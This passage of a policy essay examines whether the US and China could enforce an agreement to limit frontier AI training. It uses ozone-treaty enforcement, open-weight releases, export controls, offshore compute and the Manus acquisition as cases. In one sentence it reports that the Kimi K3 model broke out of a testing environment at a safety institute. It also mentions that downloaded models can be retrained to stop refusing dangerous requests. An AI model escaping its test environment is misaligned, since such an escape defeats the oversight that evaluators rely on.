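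The timing suggests that foreign exposure was not the only thing that made Beijing act. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and another gas associated with CFC-11 production fell one to two years before those of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and early 2018. When reporters from The New York Times visited Xingfu in June 2018, officials were closing factories there. Local enforcement had probably begun before the scientists published, and the publicity then turned it into a national effort.

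In Putnam's terms, this looks like involuntary defection. Beijing gained almost nothing from cheaper foam and risked losing goodwill and money, since Japan hinted that it might be hard to keep supporting the treaty's fund at the same level. The case therefore shows how well the party-state can enforce a promise that it wants to keep and that requires little sacrifice. Officials had to close some small plants and push foam makers towards legal substitutes, whereas an AI pause would require them to halt work at some of the country's most valued companies.

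### Smuggled refrigerants in the European Union

The European Union had a similar problem around the same time. In 2015 it began to reduce the supply of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners but strongly warm the climate. The European Commission gives importers and producers annual quotas, while national customs and environment agencies do most of the enforcement. A large cut took effect in 2018, and the prices of some refrigerants rose to several times their earlier level. Smugglers then brought in cheaper gas, much of it made in China, through countries such as Turkey and Ukraine.

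EIA compared customs records with the quotas and estimated in 2019 that illegal imports in 2018 were about 16% of the legal limit. Customs officers often could not check at the border whether an importer had any quota left, and penalties varied widely between countries. In 2024 the EU responded with a regulation that requires member states to allow fines of at least five times the value of the gas.

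In Europe, as in China, central officials made a legal product scarce and relied on local agencies to stop the illegal trade that followed. European enforcement was not obviously faster. But outsiders could estimate the smuggling in Europe from published trade data, whereas in China they needed air samples and undercover interviews.

The smuggling broke EU law, but it probably did not break the EU's promise to other countries, because the EU's quota was well below the Montreal Protocol limit that applied from 2019. Governments could leave a similar margin in an AI agreement. If a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, a government could set its domestic cap at half that, so a lab that slightly exceeded the domestic cap would not put the country in breach. A margin would not help against a lab that ignored the cap altogether.

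### Provinces that compete for AI companies

Chinese local governments now court AI companies much as they once courted factories. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that at least 17 cities had promised "computing vouchers" to help startups pay for data-centre time. In March 2025, state funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of roughly 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in Zhipu within about three weeks. Later that year, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

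This competition has produced more data centres than the market needed. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that much of the new capacity stood idle. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Local governments had pursued his national priorities more eagerly than he wanted, despite the system's supposed centralisation.

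These investments would give some cities a direct stake in resisting a limit on training. A city that owns part of a lab could ask Beijing for an exemption or misreport what a local data centre is doing. The owners of idle data centres would also have a reason to accept customers without asking many questions. But local protection has limits, because Beijing can deal directly with the executives of a famous company, as it did with Jack Ma. It could not do this with the foam makers, which were much too small and numerous.

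### Would a forbidden training run be easier to stop?

Possible offenders would be easier to find among AI companies. The number of Chinese companies able to train a frontier model is closer to the number of legal chemical producers, about 50, which regulators supervised fairly well, than to the number of foam makers, which runs into the thousands.

A frontier lab also cannot move around like a small chemical plant. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, roughly 40% of its maximum, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 chips. They would cost something like $1 billion and use as much electricity as a small city. Provincial officials and the state-owned grid operator would know about a data centre of that size.

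This advantage depends on the threshold. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the same calculation gives about 320 chips, or 40 ordinary AI servers, which would fit in a corner of an underused data centre. A cap that low would leave Beijing with an enforcement problem similar to the one it had in the foam industry, with many possible offenders, cheap equipment and local officials who might prefer not to know about violations.

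Foreign governments would find a breach of an AI agreement harder to detect than CFC-11 production. The gas drifted to South Korea, Japan and Hawaii, where scientists could measure it without China's permission. A training run releases nothing comparable, and satellites show only the outside of the data centre. If a company kept the model to itself, foreign governments might learn nothing about the run without an informant, a successful spy or access to the data centre. Beijing could also deny a breach more easily, since no independent measurements would contradict it.

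Late detection would also do more damage with AI than it did with CFC-11. Illegal production may have added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the world's foam and equipment, and that gas will leak out for decades. Even so, production probably stopped soon enough to avoid a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. Once the plants closed, the amount of gas could not increase. Closing a data centre would not limit an AI model in that way, because anyone who had copied the weights could run the model elsewhere.

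## Open-weight developers, universities and startups

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, so nobody needs to steal it. Once a company has published the weights, neither the company nor its government can take them back. A promise that binds only the largest labs also doesn't cover smaller developers, who may reach the same capability later with much less computing power.

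### Why nobody can recall published weights

On 27 July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. If Hugging Face, the American platform where many developers share models, deleted its copy, all other existing copies would still work. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop them from spreading.

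K3 is harder to run than to store, because it would need at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold the compressed weights in memory. That rules out most individuals but not a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

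A promise to test models before release matters more for open-weight models than for others. Anthropic could switch off two models within hours in June because it controlled access to them. If evaluators found a dangerous ability in K3 a week after its release, nobody could switch it off.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If better algorithms and data cut that requirement threefold a year, it will be 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. If they cut it sixfold a year, it will be 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, not much more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The table also gives the number of H100 chips needed for a 90-day run, at the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed earlier.

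| Years from now | Compute if it falls threefold a year | H100 chips | Compute if it falls sixfold a year | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

At $30,000 a chip, 1,200 chips would cost $36 million and 150 would cost $4.5 million. A developer could rent them for less, and would need fewer if the chips were newer.

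These rates are very uncertain. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, working with the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen slightly less than threefold a year. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold, so the sixfold rate is slightly outside their range. They measured how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, and the compute needed for a skill such as hacking may fall at a different rate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the gains appear mainly in large training runs. If so, small developers would catch up more slowly.

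The best open-weight models are much less than three years behind the frontier, because their developers are not small. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Xinhua noted that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one independent index in July 2026, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The gap also depends on the test. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* compares DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a set of very hard academic questions. Without tools, DeepSeek's model scored 36.8 and Anthropic's 56.3. When both could search and run code, DeepSeek's scored 63.9 and Anthropic's 63.6. A lag of a few months is a reasonable estimate for many practical tasks but probably too short for reasoning without tools.

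### China's draft export controls

China's 2026 attempt to regulate exports of its most advanced models is a useful test of how far a government can control open releases.

At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts discussed a tiered system, according to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The state could bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them inside China.

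In the weeks before 8 July, China's commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access and other controls. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund AI startups. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, adds that the ministry had spoken to companies about limiting foreign downloads of their model weights.

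Moonshot published K3 later that month anyway, and Xinhua, the state news agency, praised it. Xinhua presented Chinese open models as a source of affordable AI for poorer countries and contrasted them with the "closed" path of Western companies. It reported that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Any Chinese promise to stop such releases would mean giving up some of that influence.

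#### The three tests

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Officials have revised it regularly since 2001. The previous revision, in July 2025, added battery-making technologies, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains.

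The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts 6 prohibited and 17 restricted AI technologies. The prohibited technologies include software that uses AI to generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China calls "core data", its most sensitive class of information. Companies could export restricted technologies with a licence.

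The draft would require a licence for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had met the compute test, according to ChinaTalk, which cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four had met the parameter test. Many Chinese labs use mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a small part of their network for each piece of text. Such a model takes less compute to train than its size suggests, so it can meet the parameter test without meeting the compute test. But a lab could avoid the parameter test by staying just under 2 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed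 chips to fit American export rules.

The ranking test gives officials the most discretion. The draft does not name a ranking organisation, and the rankings could measure usage, safety or training efficiency as well as performance, so a company might have to ask whether it needs a licence.

#### Open-source releases under the draft

The draft restricts open-source releases much less than the discussions in July suggested it would. It excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. If a company wants to open-source restricted technology, the ministry proposes an automatic licence that would let the export go ahead as soon as the company files for it. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson who presented this as support for open-source development. Shivam's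 (2026) *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was still unclear what the process would mean in practice.

The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), so it would not help a developer of prohibited malicious-code software. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps and online services, but putting such a model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export.

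The public-domain exclusion reflects the fact that the state has no practical way to recover published weights. But ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion also gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

The duty to register exports is already in force, though the rest of the catalogue revision is still a draft. It also covers exports that were under way on 16 October. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim duty in earlier revisions. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes a report by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster that, within six days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released models openly and licensed them abroad.

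The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version since.

#### Control, anticipation or commercial interest

Chinese companies changed some of their releases while the draft was open for comment. About a week after the draft appeared, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had cut hacking material from the model's data. Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, though it promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

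There is some evidence of direct state control. China's internet regulator had already made MiniMax add safeguards against malicious code, and DeepSeek and MiniMax complied with the new registration requirement within days. But no public evidence shows that officials ordered Moonshot or Tencent to weaken their models, or told Alibaba to withhold its weights.

Anticipation of the proposed ban on malicious-code technology better explains the reduced cyber functions, since the proposal gave companies a reason to act before anyone forced them to. Moonshot probably started preparing its data before 16 October, because the model appeared so soon afterwards, but the draft would not have surprised the industry. Officials began work on it in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies, which helped to shape the rules. Two Beijing lawyers quoted in etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用*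 (2026) said that the published text reflected several of the companies' concerns.

Moonshot had other reasons for caution. K3 had broken out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and American labs were restricting their own models with strong hacking skills. Moonshot might have made the same changes without any draft, especially if it wanted foreign companies to trust its products.

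Alibaba's decision looks more commercial. Until August, it had sold access to its Max models instead of publishing them. That month it announced that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but three months later it offered a preview of Qwen4-Max only through monthly subscriptions costing 39 to 312 yuan. OhmyNews interprets this as a way to tie customers to Alibaba's other software. Moonshot's release of the even larger K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026) supports that reading, because the draft had evidently not made it impossible to publish a model above 2 trillion parameters.

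Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the outflow of models but is making clear that it can. These events did not test whether it can, though the party-state's treatment of Alibaba and Didi makes that plausible. A test would be a company obeying an order to keep a frontier model private when it badly wanted to publish the model and had customers waiting for it.

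The draft also concerns exports, so a Chinese company could still train a model of any size at home. Its main value for an agreement on restraint may be its registration system. If that system continues, Beijing will have a list of large models whose technology a company wants to export, with the same compute threshold as California's. The list would not cover models whose technology stays in China.

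### Published technology in the United States

American export regulations generally exempt published technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, such as by posting it on an open website. A related exemption for fundamental research lets university labs share results with foreign colleagues without a licence if they intend to publish them. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule, which the Trump administration later rescinded, added some model weights to the department's control list but excluded published weights.

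Publishing a model's weights takes the model outside export control in the United States and would do so under the Chinese draft, but China would require a company to file first. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June could not restrict weights already online. It might not stop a company from publishing new ones either, because US regulations generally do not require a licence to publish unclassified technology.

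The Commerce Department could try to narrow this exemption for the weights of dangerous models. It has done so for computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun, which remain under export control even after someone posts them online.

A developer would probably challenge such a rule under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program, and he sued. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel in San Francisco ruled 2–1 in his favour. It held that source code can be expression and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens.

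The *Bernstein* case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not say how far the government could still regulate it.

The reasoning also fits model weights imperfectly. The *Bernstein* majority stressed that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and it left open whether the same protection covers code that only a machine can read. Nobody can read 2 trillion weights the way a programmer reads source code. A developer could reply that scientists publish weights so that others can study a model, and courts have not settled the question.

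#### Who publishes models in the United States

Some of the largest American companies have published model weights. In July 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is nearly twice the estimate for the largest Chinese models released by October 2026, but below the American thresholds.

Nvidia is trying to increase the number of open developers. In March 2026 it announced the Nemotron Coalition, whose members pool data and computing resources to build open frontier models. In July it added the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose partners include Microsoft and IBM. The alliance argues that security teams need models they can inspect and run themselves. Shivam notes that Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because their wider use can increase demand for its chips. A limit that covered all developers would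 therefore meet opposition from a chip supplier as well as the labs.

University labs fall below every compute threshold now in force or proposed in the United States. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100 chips for its researchers in 2024. At the rate used in the table, the cluster could perform about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, less than 1% of 10²⁶. But if the compute needed to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP fell by a factor of three each year, by 2029 the same cluster could train an equivalent model in about a year, or in about 45 days if it fell by a factor of six each year.

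Researchers can do a lot with little compute by starting from somebody else's weights. In early 2025 a team at Stanford and other institutions took an open model from Alibaba and trained it on 1,000 worked solutions to difficult questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on some competition mathematics. A run that small would fall below every proposed compute cap. But most of the model's ability came from Alibaba's original training, so the result doesn't show that a university could have built the whole model with so little compute.

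### If only a few companies can train frontier models

Supporters of an agreement can reply that these developers would have only a small effect, or none until later. Very few companies can assemble 32,000 advanced chips, and if a follower takes three years to reach today's frontier, governments have three years to prepare. Smaller developers also depend heavily on the largest labs' discoveries, so a pause at those labs would probably slow everyone else.

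That reply works well for a short pause. After one year at the threefold rate, a developer would still need more than 10,000 H100s to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. After five years, it would need only about 130 at the threefold rate, or about four at the sixfold rate. Compute requirements would probably not fall that quickly during a pause, but even if they fell much more slowly, developers outside the agreement would eventually be able to match the capability. When the aim is to keep everyone from building a particular dangerous system, a delay is useful only if governments use it to prepare defences or extend the rules.

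The reply also depends on a threshold low enough to cover the few companies that matter. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, a joint cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would not have blocked any model a Chinese company had released by October 2026, including one that ranked third in the world. American labs would see this as a limit on them alone. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would affect the largest Chinese models, but the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would also fall below that cap after about two years at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate.

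Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on what companies may publish as well as what they may train. Many small developers build on weights from a few companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta and Nvidia. Washington and Beijing can identify these companies, so they could restrict the supply of powerful new weights without inspecting every startup and university. But earlier releases would stay available, and companies elsewhere could keep publishing. Nvidia's coalition, for example, includes Mistral AI of France and Sarvam of India, which an agreement between the United States and China would not bind.

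## Foreign data centres and companies that operate in several countries

A company facing a limit at home may be able to train its model using offshore compute, which is data-centre capacity outside its home country, usually rented over the internet. A government that has promised to restrain its labs may then have no authority over the data centre where the training takes place.

### A Chinese lab in a Malaysian data centre

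Suppose a Chinese lab rents all 4,000 H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre for 90 days. A Singaporean company owns the data centre. Nvidia designed the chips in the United States, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip assumed earlier, the lab could train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁵.

A state can regulate what happens on its territory and can usually regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. But its officials need the host country's consent to inspect a building in that country. The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made goods. Under its foreign direct product rule, American export law covers a chip made in Taiwan if the manufacturer relied on certain American technology.

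| State | Legal basis | What it could see | How it could stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Territory | Chip imports, electricity use, the inside of the building | Order the operator to disconnect the lab, or cut the power |
| Singapore | Nationality of the data centre's owner | The owner's contracts and accounts | Order the owner to end the contract |
| China | Nationality of the lab | The lab's plans, staff and spending | Order the lab to stop |
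| United States | Foreign-made goods built with US technology | What chip sellers and the data centre report about customers | Require a licence, punish the owner, refuse it more chips |

Malaysia could stop the run most directly, but it would not be a party to an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and the data centre brings it investment. It might also fail to recognise the run. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would show that 4,000 chips were in use, but not whether they were training one large model or answering questions for thousands of customers.

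Chinese officials could find out about the training run more easily, because the lab's managers know what they are training. But China's registration system covers only services offered to the public in China, so officials might hear of the run only if they asked.

Whether this run broke an agreement would depend on the agreement's wording. If China promised only that no run on Chinese territory would exceed the cap, the lab would not have broken the agreement. If China took responsibility for its companies everywhere, the run would be a breach, but Beijing could not send inspectors without Malaysia's permission. The lab could also argue that a foreign subsidiary had rented the chips, so the agreement would need a rule on parent companies.

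### Chinese labs in Asia and American labs in the Gulf

Chinese companies have rented a lot of computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. An October 2023 rule barred exporters from sending such chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies appeared able to rent the best chips even though they could not lawfully buy them.

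The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. Their employer had earlier rented through a Singaporean subsidiary, but set up a Malaysian company with local directors when suppliers began to check customers more closely. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by foreign companies. DeepSeek was an exception because it had earlier bought enough Nvidia chips to train in China. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and there is no reliable public figure for how much training Chinese companies do abroad.

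American labs have gone to the Gulf for cheap energy and investment. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building a one-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The partners expected to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In November 2025 xAI and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom. These are planned capacities, and the finished sites may be smaller.

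If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, one gigawatt could power roughly 700,000 of them. They could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, 20 times a cap of 10²⁶. Beijing would therefore have good reason to reject an American promise that covered only American soil. A promise that covered American companies everywhere would bind OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, but not G42 if it trained its own model there. Washington could extend the cap to G42 by writing it into the licences under which G42 receives its chips.

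### Why renting a chip was not an export

For years the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a company selling computing power exports nothing, because the chips stay in the data centre and only the results reach the customer. The bureau supported a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, by an overwhelming majority according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but it has not become law.

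The Biden administration had tried to control the chips by country. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China could get almost none, and most others faced limits on quantity. American cloud companies could qualify for easier terms if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The same rule put some model weights on the export-control list.

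A system like this would have made an American promise easier to keep by keeping most American-owned computing power in places where the United States or a close ally could inspect it. Chip companies and several foreign governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not fully replace the rule over the next 18 months.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

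The replacement rule came four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

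| Control | What needs a licence | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Advanced chips in any foreign data centre that gives companies from China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power | Systems used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports them |
| Five countries | Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the supplier reports monthly |
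| United Arab Emirates | Advanced chips going to the country | Transactions involving only preapproved entities |

The reason given for the controls on the five countries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is a high risk of diversion, meaning resale to forbidden buyers. The rule's summary does not mention the Emirates. The source here for the requirement on the Emirates is *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis of the full rule by the law firm Holland & Knight.

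#### How much a Chinese lab may rent

The remote-access control applies above 12 million points of total processing performance, the same chip score used in the 2022 export rule. An H100 scores about 15,832, so the limit is roughly 758 H100s. A lab with that many could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. It would need around two years to train a model as large as the biggest Chinese ones released by October 2026, if Epoch AI's estimate of their size is right.

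The limit applies to the computing power a lab can use at any moment, not to the total used to train a model, so a lab could stay within it by training for longer. The bureau adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share work over a network. A lab that rented 750 chips in each of many data centres would have to link the sites to train one model across them, so the bureau would count their capacity together.

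Companies also cannot avoid the control by renting through a subsidiary, because it depends on who the customer's ultimate parent is. Chip sellers must find out whom a data centre serves and who owns those customers. If the data centre will not provide this information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. These checks could later help Washington verify a Chinese promise, but they would not reveal computing done on Chinese-made chips bought without an American supplier.

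In the Malaysian example, the Singaporean owner would need a licence to serve the Chinese lab, even with chips already in the building. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a change in how a data centre uses its chips can trigger the requirement. If an American company owned the data centre, its supplier could send it new chips without a Malaysian licence, but the company would still need a licence to rent the lab that much computing power.

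#### Gaps and legal doubts

Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". A lab that started a 90-day training run on the day the rule took effect could finish it by the deadline. Refusing the data centre's owner more chips after that would punish the owner but would not delete the model.

The control also does not apply to chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese lab could rent 4,000 H100s in Texas without breaking this rule, although American officials could at least send inspectors there.

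The bureau maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable, and many companies had read the older rule differently.

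It is also unclear whether the bureau has the power to regulate a foreign company's rental service. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. A data-centre owner could cite that support in court. The bureau's best answer is probably that it regulates the use of a chip it already controls, and that renting out the chip is one such use.

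Washington has leverage even if it loses that argument. The bureau has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip controls. Malaysia has the territorial power to disconnect the lab, and this threat gives it a reason to do so. Global Times (2026) reported during the Xi-Trump meeting in Shenzhen that China's foreign and commerce ministries oppose the rule.

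### China's controls on models sent abroad

American officials try to keep chips from Chinese labs, while China's draft export catalogue would require companies to get a licence before putting covered Chinese models on infrastructure abroad. Companies would not need a licence to serve foreign customers from computers in China.

This distinction is hard to apply to foreign-owned servers. Suppose a Chinese company loads its model onto a server in Singapore that belongs to an American cloud provider, and only the company's own staff have the password. The company could say that it has transferred nothing. Officials could reply that the server's owner, or the Singaporean police, might still gain access to the weights. The case might be different if the server belonged to Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary.

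A model trained abroad from the beginning is even harder for Chinese officials to control, because its weights are created outside China and never have to be exported. The draft also covers the engineers and source code that the lab would have to send abroad. But some of its tests, such as a model's place in world rankings, apply to a finished model, so officials could not use them until training ended. They could keep the engineers in China by refusing to approve their foreign travel.

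The lab in Malaysia might therefore need permission from Beijing to send its code, and the data centre's owner might need permission from Washington to serve the lab. Both governments would then have a record of the project. But neither government wrote its rules to limit the size of models, and neither could rely on the other's records until they were shared.

### Manus and the attempt to leave China

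Manus is an AI agent for tasks such as research. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022. Chinese state media praised the product when it launched in March 2025, and two months later the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for the company.

The American government then investigated Benchmark under rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI. A source told AFP that Butterfly Effect had planned to move only a small team to Singapore, but decided to move all its operations because of the investigation (Anews, *Caught between great powers*, 2026). In mid-2025 the company laid off dozens of people in Beijing and Wuhan, moved its core staff and blocked users in China. On 29 December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion.

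By March 2026 the Chinese government was reviewing the purchase and had barred two of the co-founders from leaving China, according to press reports. On 27 April the state planning agency announced that the government had prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. It acted under rules for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment, which had been in place since 2021. Although Manus operated from Singapore, Butterfly Effect was still registered as a company in China.

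Meta and Manus complied. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its internal systems, and The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) cited a report that early investors, including Tencent, planned to pay $2 billion for Manus. Manus also had to delete some user data created after the purchase, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. It became independent again on 1 September. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (2026) reported that weeks later it was hiring a team to build products for China.

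In October, Manus raised more than $500 million, and its two co-founders had by then appeared at a product launch in Singapore, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026). Their reappearance after the sale collapsed fits the view that the travel restrictions were a means of pressure, but does not prove it.

#### Can a company leave its government's reach?

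Beijing still had power over Manus after the company moved its headquarters and staff to Singapore. Its parent was still a Chinese company, and Beijing was able to stop two of its co-founders from leaving China even though they were based in Singapore. Sherlock Xia, of the law firm Yenlex, told AFP that relocation was no longer a viable way for a company to shed its Chinese identity. Meta also had a financial reason to comply, since it received about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, though it has not said that this affected its decision.

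Manus was an easier case for Beijing than a lab trying to escape a training cap would be, because the sale it had to stop was public and both companies had something to lose in China. A secret training run would be harder to notice, and Beijing would have fewer people to pressure. Founders who saw what happened to Manus may also set up their companies abroad from the start, with no Chinese parent. Beijing would then have much less hold over them, unless they had family or investors in China.

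Beijing also took a long time to reverse the purchase. It banned the deal four months after Meta announced it, and Manus needed another four months to separate. A lab could complete two 90-day training runs in those eight months. The companies could return money and delete data, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned.

The United States can also undo a foreign purchase. In 2019 its committee on foreign investment made the Chinese company Kunlun agree to sell Grindr, an American dating app it had already bought. But the US government has no ready equivalent of China's travel approvals for AI staff, and the November rule removed model weights from the export-control list. An American lab could now copy its weights to Abu Dhabi without a licence under that list, unless the Commerce Department sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The lab would still need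 chips there, and American officials decide who in the Gulf receives them.

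## Company safety pledges in place of state commitments

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. The leading AI labs in the United States and China have signed several since 2023, mostly at the request of governments or organizations close to governments. If companies kept such pledges under pressure, a government that lacks the power to order restraint could offer another state its companies' pledges instead of a commitment of its own.

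### Four sets of promises

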